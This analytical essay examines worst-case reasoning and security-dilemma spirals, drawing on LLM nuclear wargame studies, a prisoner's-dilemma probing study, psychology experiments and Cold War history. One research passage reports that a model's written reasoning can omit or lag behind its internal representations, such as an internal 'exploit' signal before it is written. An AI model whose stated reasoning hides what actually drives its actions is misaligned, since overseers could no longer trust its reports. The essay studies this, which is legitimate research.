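| **GPT-5.2** | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |
| **Gemini** | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |

The escalation did not come from all the models assuming the worst possible opponent. If they had predicted the most damaging action every turn, they would all have greatly overestimated their opponents' aggression on average. GPT-5.2 underestimated it, and only Gemini noticeably overestimated it.

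But the models predicted only one action by the opponent. Payne did not ask them to compare how the opponent would behave later if they held back and if they escalated, which is the forecast that matters most for reassurance. In the arming game's terms, the models' forecast gives a single probability of hostility, but the agent would need both h(restrain) and h(arm). A model could predict its opponent accurately on every turn and still treat the opponent's hostility as fixed.

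No model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Models de-escalated only by using less force. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

Payne could observe the opponent's next turn after 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes threats and signals. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these actions, and after 18% of actions at or above the 450 mark. An appendix reports that they de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases of nuclear use. Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked more often than they deterred. To support that conclusion, he would also need to show how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions, which these figures don't include. A 25% rate would be a success for deterrence if opponents de-escalated only 10% of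 the time after milder actions.

### Two diagnoses of a spiral

Claude twice described its situation in terms of the spiral model and drew opposite conclusions. In a game between Claude and Gemini, each had been told that the other was about to launch a first strike. On the first turn, Claude noted that the intelligence it had received was uncertain and that acting on a mistake could trigger the attack it wanted to prevent. On the fourth turn, it wrote that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated.

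On the fifth turn of a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". It then chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes, arguing that if it backed down, every rival would learn that sustained pressure could break its resolve. The game ended in a knockout two turns later.

The two decisions may be consistent, since an agent can accept the spiral model for its opponent and the deterrence model for the states that are watching. Claude evidently recognised that escalation was dangerous in both games, but in the second it gave more weight to the effect of restraint on others. Payne had supplied that argument in the scenario by warning the declining power that backing down would bring challenges around the world.

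The result of the game against Gemini is also awkward for advocates of reassurance, because the side that de-escalated lost. Payne reports that Gemini de-escalated in response to Claude's patience, as the spiral model predicts, and that Claude then gradually gained the upper hand and won.

The simulation also produced accidental threats. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended, and only the side responsible knew when this happened. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none ever did, and opponents took the accidents as deliberate. Because the chance of an accident was low, most nuclear-level actions were probably intended, but the models still missed an obvious chance to reassure their opponents.

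### Restraint that opponents exploited

GPT-5.2 provides the study's best evidence for the deterrence model. Without a deadline, it signalled and practised restraint, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. According to Payne, opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might be "interpreting restraint as weakness", but continued as before.

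So GPT-5.2's restraint did influence its counterparts' choices, but it had the opposite effect of reassuring them. An agent that correctly predicted this response would have expected restraint to make matters worse. A minimax agent would not have needed to predict it, because it would never have relied on the opponent's goodwill.

It is less certain that GPT-5.2's restraint changed its opponents' aims. Claude escalated against every opponent. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, its game with Gemini reached 850 points and its game with GPT-5.2 reached 575. Claude may have aimed to win at any opponent's expense and met less resistance from GPT-5.2. Claude's comments on GPT-5.2's weakness support the deterrence model, but an attacker with fixed aims would have produced much the same outcomes.

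When GPT-5.2 played that scenario against itself, the game lasted the full forty turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One side slowly lost territory, but neither was decisively defeated. The same restraint that had failed against Claude and Gemini kept the conflict from spiraling when the counterpart was also restrained.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Its median peak rose from 175 points in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. It won six of its eight deadline games and used nuclear weapons in all of them. Its opponents had often learned to expect restraint. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

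GPT-5.2 was the kind of counterpart that a worst-case agent guards against. It had been genuinely peaceful for many turns, but its peacefulness depended on there being another turn. Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that empty warnings might conceal a real strike, but Gemini still predicted a milder action and lost the game.

### Briefings, scoring and small samples

Some of the hostility in these games came from the instructions. Payne made one leader cautious and concerned with his image, and the other unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Each side also received an unflattering assessment of its rival. GPT-5.2 described Gemini as prone to "erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously high risk tolerance". It attributed this description to the leadership profile, and the briefing uses almost the same words, though Payne presents the judgment as having emerged organically.

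Payne responds to this kind of objection by noting that every model played both roles and that the models behaved differently under identical briefings. That is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how hostile any of them would have been without the briefings.

The scoring matters at least as much. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. This made the contest zero-sum, so each model was right to treat its opponent as trying to defeat it. Payne suggests that training or fear for reputation may explain why no model made a concession, but a simpler explanation is that any side that conceded lost territory. GPT-5.2, and reassurance in general, would have done better in a game that rewarded both sides for avoiding war.

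The samples are also small. The evidence that GPT-5.2 fails without deadlines consists of four losses. Payne acknowledges that the deadline's effect can't be fully separated from the scenario's, because the deadline games used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that all the simulations were in English, and asks whether cultural associations in another language could strengthen a model's restraint.

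### Mistaking tit-for-tat for an enemy

Neither study shows an agent creating hostility and then mistaking it for the counterpart's nature. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, come closer. They had a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial ones, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against five simple programs. Three did not respond to the model's moves: one always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The fourth played tit-for-tat, and the fifth cooperated until the model first defected and always defected after that. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, seeing only the ten most recent rounds.

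Das and Dube stopped the model after every sentence of its reasoning and gave it two multiple-choice questions, about which opponent it faced and what it would do. They recorded the probability of each answer, which let them track how the model's estimate of its opponent changed within a single round.

As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for the program that always defects. The model's probability of defecting then rose above one half. Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model's own defections had caused all of its opponent's. In rounds where it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

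Das and Dube note that after ten rounds of mutual defection, the two opponents look identical in the record. Only trying cooperation could distinguish them. Apart from the problem with memory, the model also abandoned correct answers. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning. Its confidence also grew over the game whether or not it was correct.

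This is the best evidence here of a language model treating hostility it had provoked as a fixed trait of its opponent. The evidence comes from one small model, and the link between belief and action is a correlation. Changes in the model's answer about the opponent tended to come before changes in its intended move, but this connection was weaker for tit-for-tat than for opponents that always cooperated or always defected.

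### Stated reasons as evidence

All of these studies rely on text that a model wrote or on answers it gave. Chupilkin cautions that the private logs are generated text and do not give direct access to a psychological state. On this view, the logs are useful because the reasons in them change predictably when the game changes.

A model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect its choice. Das and Dube used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, and found "exploit" among the leading candidates about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the written reasoning. A model may therefore represent the danger of exploitation well before it writes about it, or without writing about it at all.

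A model's stated answer can also be less accurate than the information in its internal activity. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple statistical predictors to read hidden facts about a game, such as the opponent's strategy, from the internal activity of three open models. In four of five comparisons, these predictors were more accurate than the model's own answers. The internal estimates had limited influence on play, and acting optimally on them would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

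An agent's stated model of its opponent can thus differ from its internal one, and its action may follow neither. In Payne's simulation, during a crisis over the survival of its regime, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might be "biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

Stated reasons are still useful because they show which considerations came up. The logs show that a model can produce a maximin argument without being asked for one, as GPT-5 did, or give reassurance as a reason for restraint, as Sonnet did. To find out which consideration decided the action, a researcher has to vary the consideration and see whether the action changes.

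### A test for fixed hostility

The arming game offers a way to do this. Take the counterpart that five rounds of arming had made hostile with a probability of 0.85, and that restraint could still calm. Give the agent the payoffs, the number of rounds left, and a long record of how this counterpart has responded to both kinds of conduct. Then vary the number of rounds and the payoff for restraint towards a benign counterpart:

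| Agent | One round left, payoff 4 | Three rounds left, payoff 4 | One round left, payoff 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax** | Arms | Arms | Arms |
| **Averages, but takes hostility as fixed** | Arms | Arms | Restrains |
| **Averages and counts the response** | Arms | Restrains | Restrains |

With one round left, all three agents arm because there is no time to benefit from reassuring the counterpart. With three rounds left, only the agent that accounts for the counterpart's response restrains itself. Once the payoff rises to 400, the agent that weighs probabilities acts differently from the one that considers only the worst case.

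The researcher should ask the agent how likely the counterpart is to be hostile after the agent arms and after it shows restraint. These questions belong in a separate set of runs, because asking them in every run might put the idea of reassurance into the agent's reasoning. If the agent gives the same figure for both despite the record, it has missed how the counterpart responds to its conduct. If it gives different figures but arms with three rounds left, it has recognized that response without acting on it, much like the models that Sobotka and colleagues studied.

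The test also needs counterparts that don't reward restraint. One should be hostile 85% of the time whatever the agent does, and another should become more hostile after the agent shows restraint. Otherwise a model that had only learned to be agreeable would pass. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

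*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simulated race to develop AI in which the unsafe choice always wins a single round but raises the winner's risk of a setback. The study compares play with four strategies, which are always playing safe, always playing unsafe, and copying the opponent after either a safe or an unsafe start. Against an opponent that always plays safe, always playing safe and copying after a safe start produce identical moves, so an observer can tell which one an agent is using only if the opponent changes its behaviour.

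Newer models need to be tested separately. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a move without regret 99% of the time in games that the researchers could solve, so calculation errors may explain less of its behaviour than they do for older models. But the benchmark scores these moves against an equilibrium strategy, and a model can play well against such an opponent without considering how to make it less hostile. Language-model counterparts can respond to how they are treated. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, agents steered other models' learning towards exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and towards coordination in the Stag Hunt. In the proposed test, an agent that restrained itself with every counterpart would lose to the counterpart that reads restraint as weakness, just as GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games.

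## Experiments with people

Psychologists described people mistaking a reaction for a fixed trait long before anyone tested language models. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, used results from earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments to compare cooperative and competitive players' beliefs about other people. They inferred that cooperators expect to meet both kinds of player, while competitors expect everyone to be competitive. On a chart of players' own orientations against those they expect from others, cooperators spread along one side and competitors gather at a corner, forming the triangle that gives the triangle hypothesis its name.

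Kelley and Stahelski argue that a player's own conduct determines what he learns about others. When a competitor defects, his cooperative partner starts defecting in self-defence and then looks to him like another competitor. For example, suppose half of all players play tit-for-tat and the other half always defect. A player who always defects and plays ten rounds against each kind meets defection in 19 of the 20 rounds. A tit-for-tat player facing the same partners meets constant cooperation from one and constant defection from the other, so he learns that people differ.

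Kelley and Stahelski also found that people with strongly authoritarian attitudes resembled the competitors in conduct and beliefs, while people with weakly authoritarian attitudes resembled the cooperators. Psychologists had mostly explained such beliefs as projection, in which people attribute their own motives to others for reasons deep in their personality. In Kelley and Stahelski's account, the competitors draw a natural conclusion from evidence they have helped to create.

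### Tests of the triangle hypothesis

The evidence for the hypothesis was largely correlational and came mainly from one kind of game. In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) relay Miller and Holmes's 1975 objection that the effect may depend on the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The game allows only two moves, so a cooperator can protect himself only by making the same move as the competitor. Outside the laboratory, he might complain, leave or ask for an explanation, which would give the competitor a better chance of recognising him as a cooperator.

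Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, tested Kelley and Stahelski's hypothesis directly. They classified 158 people as cooperators or noncooperators, paired each with a cooperator or a noncooperator, and varied whether the payoffs encouraged cooperation or competition. The results largely supported the hypothesis. Noncooperators expected competition and misidentified cooperative opponents, while cooperators expected opponents to vary and judged each one by how they played. But in mixed pairs, each player's behaviour moved towards the other's, so cooperators also influenced noncooperators. Schlenker and Goldman suggested minor revisions to the hypothesis to allow for this.

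A larger experiment produced evidence against it. In *Role enactment versus typology*, Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981) tested 784 undergraduates to see whether competitors who agreed to play a cooperator would come to see others as cooperators do. They concluded that a person's view of others depends on the role he has chosen at the time, not on a stable personality type.

That finding undermines the claim that competitors are a fixed type of person, and it may also weaken the explanation based on experience. If people adopt whatever beliefs suit their current role, a competitor could expect competition before any partner had responded to him. None of the three studies contradicts the link between competing and expecting competition, or the claim that a competitor can lead a partner who would have preferred to cooperate to compete instead. It is still unclear how much of the competitor's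 belief comes from those partners.

### Three reasons for competing

A person may compete because he follows a worst-case rule, wrongly believes others are hostile, or prefers to come out ahead. A researcher could separate these explanations with two changes to the arming game.

Suppose three agents all arm at first. The first is a minimax agent. The second weighs outcomes by probability but wrongly puts the chance that its counterpart is hostile at 0.6. The third shares that belief and also values having the upper hand, so arming against a benign counterpart is worth 5 to it, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. The researcher could give the agents good evidence that the counterpart is benign, which lowers a reasonable estimate of hostility to 0.1, or could insure them against being caught unarmed, so that restraint towards a hostile counterpart is worth 1.2 instead of 0.

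| Agent | Original game | With good evidence | With insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax** | Arms | Arms | Restrains |
| **Mistaken belief** | Arms | Restrains | Restrains |
| **Competitive preference** | Arms | Arms | Arms |

Evidence changes only the choice of the agent with the mistaken belief. Insurance also changes the minimax agent's choice, because restraint then has the better worst-case outcome. Neither changes the choice of the agent that wants an advantage over its counterpart.

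None of the researchers discussed here made both changes, and none showed that people were minimax planners. Their results therefore concern the feedback, in which treating someone as hostile makes him hostile, and not the minimax algorithm. In Kelley and Stahelski's account, the feedback can start when someone who prefers to compete plays to win and forms a mistaken belief in the process.

### A false label

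To test whether an expectation of hostility can start the process by itself, researchers have to assign that expectation at random. Snyder and Swann did this with 108 male students in groups of three. Each group had a perceiver, a target, and a third man who waited for a later contest.

The perceiver and the target sat in separate rooms and competed to react faster to a signal over 24 trials, divided into eight blocks. The two men alternated control of a "noise weapon" from block to block, starting with the perceiver. The weapon sent noise into the other man's headphones at a level from 1 (inoffensive) to 6 (very irritating but not painful).

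Before the contest, the perceiver read a questionnaire that his opponent had supposedly filled in. Snyder and Swann had prepared two versions in advance. One described a man who loved contact sports and called himself cruel, aggressive and competitive, and the other described a kind, cooperative man who wrote poetry and sailed. The researchers chose at random which version each perceiver read, so it revealed nothing about his actual opponent.

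Among the perceivers, 11 of the 18 men who expected a hostile opponent (61.1%) chose noise levels averaging in the upper half of the scale, compared with 5 of the 18 who expected a gentle one (27.7%). The targets knew nothing about the labels but responded in kind. Those labeled hostile sent noise at an average level of about 4.0, and those labeled nonhostile about 3.1. The reported statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is large, though a sample of this size leaves much uncertainty about the true figure.

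The experiment had no unlabelled comparison group, so part of the gap may have arisen because the gentle label calmed both players rather than because the hostile label provoked them. Either way, the targets' hostility depended on how the perceivers treated them.

One perceiver explained afterwards, "Aggressive people play hard. I was just playing his game." He was acting on a false belief that he had been given good reason to hold. The effect of the labels also suggests that perceivers were not following a worst-case rule. A minimax player would have chosen the same noise level for both opponents, since a man who writes poetry might still be hostile.

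### Hostility towards a third person

The target then played a second contest against the third man, who knew nothing about him. Before and after the first contest, Snyder and Swann had encouraged half the targets to see their use of noise as an expression of their own character, and the other half to see it as a response to their opponent. These are the average noise levels that the targets chose:

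| Contest and explanation | Hostile label | Nonhostile label |
|---|---|---|
| **First contest, own character** | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| **First contest, response to opponent** | 3.92 | 3.02 |
| **Second contest, own character** | 4.30 | 2.70 |
| **Second contest, response to opponent** | 3.35 | 3.77 |

The explanation made no clear difference in the first contest, but it did in the second. The original label still affected targets who attributed their behaviour to their character. Targets had the noise weapon first in this contest, and the label's effect on this group was already present in the opening block, before the new opponent had done anything. The label no longer had a reliable effect on targets who saw themselves as responding to how they were treated.

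Men who had come to see themselves as hostile therefore treated their new opponents with hostility that those opponents had not caused. The opponents would have been right to guard against it from the start. A perceiver's false belief can thus create a danger that justifies other people's caution, even though the perceiver's own caution was unjustified.

Snyder and Swann conclude that they had produced a "trait" of hostility in the laboratory. That is a bold claim to base on one further contest with nine targets in each of four groups. They also chose not to check whether the targets had accepted the suggested explanations, because they feared revealing the manipulation.

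It is harder to establish whether the perceivers noticed their own part. After the contest, they rated targets with the hostile label as more aggressive, but they had read the questionnaire beforehand and might have given the same ratings without playing. Snyder and Swann acknowledge that the ratings may show only that the labels worked. They also argue that perceivers seem unaware of their influence on others, but they do not report asking the perceivers about it. Schlenker and Goldman's noncooperators provide somewhat better evidence, because they misjudged opponents whose cooperative disposition the researchers had established separately.

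### Guarding against the worst agent

An employer who fears that staff will shirk can set a minimum amount of work. This guards against the laziest worker but may offend those who would have done more. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied this problem in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using a two-player game between a principal and an agent.

Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe the rules in a replication study also titled *The Hidden Costs of Control*. The agent has 120 units of experimental money and decides how much to give to the principal, who receives two units for each unit given. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to control the agent by imposing a minimum transfer.

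Suppose the minimum is 10 units. A minimax principal always imposes it, because this raises the lowest possible transfer from 0 to 10. Suppose also that selfish agents give as little as they can, while generous agents give 30 units if the principal trusts them and 20 if he does not. Control then increases the average transfer only if more than half of all agents are selfish. If distrust reduces the generous agents' transfers by only 2 units, control increases the average once more than one agent in six is selfish. The principal therefore needs to know whether distrust reduces generous agents' transfers and by how much.

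In the original experiment, the hidden costs were large enough to undermine the benefits of control. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer repeated the version with a medium minimum and called the repetition unsuccessful. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) then reported three repetitions with 364 subjects, covering low and medium minimums. The hidden costs were mostly small, so the results largely conflicted with the original.

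*Hidden costs of control*, the later journal article by the same three researchers (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011), covers four repetitions with 476 subjects. They largely confirm that hidden costs exist, but report that these are usually too small to undermine the incentives significantly. Both papers describe an effect that exists but is smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found, although the earlier one uses the word "conflict" and the later one "confirm". FORRT's public record of replications lists the outcome for *The Hidden Costs of Control* as mixed.

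When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, their subjects behaved differently in the game from those in the original study, but gave similar answers when asked how motivated they would be in imaginary work situations. In a further experiment with 228 people, everyone received the same fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

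People thus reacted more strongly to distrust when reacting cost them nothing. With money at stake, principals were often right to impose a minimum, even though it made some agents less generous. Agents could withhold goodwill but had no way to attack the principal, so the game cannot show whether control makes people hostile.

### Unilateral concessions

In the early 1960s the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse this kind of feedback, called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, makes a small concession without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to respond. It keeps making concessions but retaliates in a limited way if the other side exploits them.

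Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested this by having 32 individuals and 32 groups each play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent stated its general intention, announced its moves in advance and retaliated to some extent when exploited. The second opponent used announcements to deceive. The third played tit-for-tat without messages, and the fourth cooperated half the time.

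GRIT drew more cooperation than the other three strategies, from both groups and individuals. Lindskold and Collins emphasise the result for groups because earlier research had found them less conciliatory. The group result is also useful for thinking about governments, since they usually make decisions as groups.

The comparison with tit-for-tat does not show which part of GRIT made the difference, because the tit-for-tat opponent could not send messages. Unannounced concessions might have worked as well, or tit-for-tat might have worked better with messages explaining its moves. But announcements alone were not enough, since the deceptive opponent made them too.

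In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time without announcing it. By the end of those rounds, GRIT's advantage had disappeared. The equal rates of cooperation fit two explanations. Steady cooperation may eventually calm players whatever came before it, in which case GRIT's benefit is that it works faster. Or players who had trusted the GRIT opponent may have begun to exploit it because it now cooperated unconditionally.

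Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory research, computer simulations and studies of relations between nations. In the laboratory and international research, he found that generally reciprocating an adversary's moves usually won cooperation when the player also made unilateral concessions to break out of mutual competition. Reciprocity alone can leave both sides copying each other's last hostile move.

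### How large a first concession should be

A concession is convincing only if a hostile player would be unwilling to make it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built this idea into a two-round game, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the game in a laboratory. In each round, each player cooperates or defects. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from defecting against a cooperator, while a hostile player gets the reverse. Both kinds get 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating with a defector. Neither player knows which kind the other is.

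The first round's payoffs are multiplied by α, which sets how much is at stake. If α is very small, a hostile player will cooperate in order to deceive the other player before the more important second round. If it is too large, a benign player will be afraid to cooperate. Let t be the level of trust, meaning the probability that the other player is benign. When trust is below one half, these payoffs give honest signalling for

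$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

The lower limit deters the hostile player from pretending, and the upper limit keeps the benign player willing to take the risk.

The next table shows each player's expected total payoff when trust is 0.2. It assumes that other benign players cooperate first, that other hostile players defect, and that benign players trust anyone who cooperates in the first round.

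| First-round stakes (α) | Benign, cooperates first | Benign, defects first | Hostile, cooperates first | Hostile, defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| **0.5** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **1.0** | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The two kinds of player prefer different first moves only at the middle level, so cooperation reveals a benign player only at that level. Kydd concludes that rational benign players can always reassure each other, however little trust they start with, if they begin with suitable stakes.

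Yoder and Haynes found that people responded to the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted, and that benign players recognised each other best when the stakes were intermediate. But the effects were much smaller than his model implies. Even in the best conditions, players remained quite uncertain after a cooperative signal, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation considerably, whereas in Kydd's model it only changes the stakes required.

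The formula suggests one reason for this. With trust at 0.2, a benign player can gain 0.1 by signalling when α is 0.5. With trust at 0.05, the workable range narrows to between 0.10 and about 0.11, and the benign player gains at most 0.01. A little extra fear, or slight doubt that the other player has understood the signal, would outweigh that gain.

Yoder and Haynes relate their results to "offensive realism", the theory that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions. They consider it incoherent as an account of rational choice, because a rational player cannot ignore a credible signal, but they think it may partly describe how people actually behave. Their subjects were more cautious than Kydd's model predicts, though they still responded to trust and the size of the stakes. A minimax player in this game would never cooperate at any stakes, because cooperating can result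 in a loss and defecting never yields less than 0.

### Taking the other side's perspective

If people fail to notice how their own conduct frightens others, asking them to imagine the other side's view seems a natural remedy. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* reports that many scholars and commentators expect this to promote peace, and the idea has influenced American foreign policy. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested it in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, using a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States.

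Kertzer and his colleagues found evidence consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies that people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. They conclude that scholars have overstated the calming effect of empathy.

This could happen even if the exercise made people better informed. Someone who realises that the other country is frightened may conclude that it is more likely to attack, and will then favour arming unless he also sees that restraint would calm it. Perspective-taking may help people estimate how hostile the other country is now without helping them estimate how restraint would change that.

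People may also misjudge the other side's perspective. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American competition with China, argues that perspective-taking is necessary but prone to biases. American observers tend to start from their own viewpoint, while Chinese observers tend towards asymmetric, adversarial perceptions. Abbe warns that perspective-taking can therefore amplify a conflict, and recommends a broader set of measures to help Americans understand Chinese decisions.

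Another explanation for escalation is that people expect firmness to work. Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that intuition favours retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They support this with a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign-policy officials, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Unlike a minimax agent, someone who arms on this intuition expects this to change the other side's conduct.

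Survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, which is a reason for caution because subjects in the experiments on control reacted more strongly when their earnings did not depend on their choices. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantially changes the results of political experiments. This only partly addresses the concern, because telling people that a scenario is hypothetical is different from removing their financial stake in it.

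Most of these subjects were students or members of the public, not the people who decide on war and peace. Kertzer (2022) analyzed 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. But leaders decide with advisers, which may make reassurance harder. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups start with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and change them less when new information arrives.

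## Evidence from international politics

Governments have faced choices something like those in the arming game, and their archives preserve some of the reasoning. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis used such records to argue that neither threats nor concessions work as a general policy, because their effect depends largely on what the other side wants. Domsalla, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, quotes two pieces of advice that Jervis drew from this. People who debate policy should ask what the adversary could do that would count as evidence against their view of it. They should also estimate how the adversary will respond if its intentions differ from those they think most likely.

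A minimax planner prepares for a hostile counterpart but does not account for how its preparations would look to a benign one.

### Overlooking one's own threat

Jervis found that statesmen often read a rival's new weapons as evidence of aggression without applying the same reasoning to their own. He adds, in a passage Domsalla quotes, that states usually blame another state's unwelcome behaviour on that state's desires and underestimate how far it is a response to their own actions. Kelley and Stahelski's competitive players made much the same mistake about their partners.

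The MIT OpenCourseWare handout offers a psychological explanation. Leaders think too well of their own conduct, believe circumstances forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. When the other side reacts with hostility, they see unprovoked malice from a rival testing their resolve. Patriotic schoolbooks make this worse by leaving out the injuries a country has done to others.

In 1950, American troops in Korea advanced towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, and China entered the war. Van Evera gives this as an example of a spiral that begins through oversight, because the United States did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping those troops away.

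At a closed party meeting in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev admitted that short-sighted Soviet policies had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the United States and Britain. Leaders seldom admit to having provoked an enemy. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, thinks Khrushchev was almost certainly right, but points out that Khrushchev never said whether the Soviet Union would have settled for less influence over its neighbours.

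Planning habits can also hide how a state's own conduct shapes its rival's intentions. Schaub (2009) writes in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* that American estimates of Soviet intentions during the Cold War combined worst-case scenarios with an analysis of what Soviet forces could do, much as a minimax calculation would.

Schaub describes two errors in deterrence. In July 1990, the American ambassador in Baghdad failed to convey that the United States would defend Kuwait if necessary, and Iraq invaded. In 1962, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to deter an American attack he believed was coming, and set off a crisis. A state that always makes threats will avoid errors like the one over Kuwait, but risks provoking a crisis, as Khrushchev did, whenever its adversary has no plan to attack.

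Early deterrence theory also mostly left out the possibility that threats could make a frightened opponent more hostile. Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, recalls that the American theorists who developed it did not deny this possibility but took an expansionist opponent for granted. Jervis considers it legitimate for a theory to cover only expansionist opponents. But almost everyone in American politics then believed that the Soviet Union was expansionist, so few people asked whether the theory applied.

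### Greed and fear

Glaser refined both models by separating two features of an adversary. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than security, and an insecure state fears attack. The two features can occur together:

| | Secure adversary | Insecure adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Little reason for conflict | Spiral model |
| **Greedy** | Deterrence model | Neither model |

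An adversary that is both greedy and insecure creates a dilemma, since threats may restrain its greed but increase its fear. Glaser's answer depends partly on the kind of arms the defender chooses. A purely defensive strategy protects the defender without threatening anyone, so it has most of the advantages of cooperation even without an agreement.

In the arming game, suppose two kinds of arms give equal protection, with a payoff of 3 against a benign counterpart and 1 against a hostile one. Offensive arms make the counterpart hostile with probability 0.8, and defensive arms with probability 0.3. The expected payoff is 1.4 for offensive arms and 2.4 for defensive arms, but the minimax value is 1 for both, so a minimax agent may well pick the offensive arms.

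The Soviet Union made this kind of mistake in Europe. Jervis finds no reason to think Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, yet they kept an excessively large army there and equipped it for the offensive. Western leaders who saw these forces had to assume the worst. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more options for using them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn.

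A frightened state cannot always be reassured. In what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, nothing the other side could reasonably offer would make the frightened state feel safe. Conciliating such a state is as fruitless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive. Jervis puts Stalin close to this category. Stalin saw rivals as mortal threats, regarded capitalist states as inevitably hostile, and needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. In the arming game, a planner needs to know how far restraint would lower h, and a counterpart's motives are only a rough guide to that.

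Schaub considers regimes that use foreign conflict to unite their people. Such a regime may want a threat from abroad. *Deterrence and Perception* compares the problem to Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale character who begged his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he felt at home. Schaub suggests protecting likely targets with passive defences, such as reinforced concrete, because they reduce the harm of an attack without giving the regime a visible enemy.

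### The offensive realist argument

Offensive realists defend something close to worst-case planning. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, great powers have the means to hurt one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, every great power wants to survive, and great powers act rationally. He concludes that great powers have good reason to fear one another and to seek as much power as they can. A state's friendly intentions do little to reduce this fear, since a new leader may not share them.

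It is hard to dispute that states can't be certain of each other's intentions. But a state may still put the probability of hostility at 0.1 or at 0.6, and these estimates call for different policies. To conclude that the state must always plan for the worst, an offensive realist has to either show that the possible loss is large enough to outweigh a low probability or adopt a rule that ignores probability.

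An agent that weighs outcomes by probability will also arm if the possible loss is large enough, so the argument from large losses does not require a minimax rule. The great powers in Mearsheimer's theory also weigh drawbacks and risks before they try to expand, so they are not pure minimax agents.

In *Dueling Realisms* (1997), Stephen Brooks identifies a dispute among realists over whether states respond to the mere possibility of conflict or to its probability. States that respond to possibility should favour military readiness over long-term prosperity whenever the two compete, while states that respond to probability will accept some military risk for greater wealth if an attack is unlikely.

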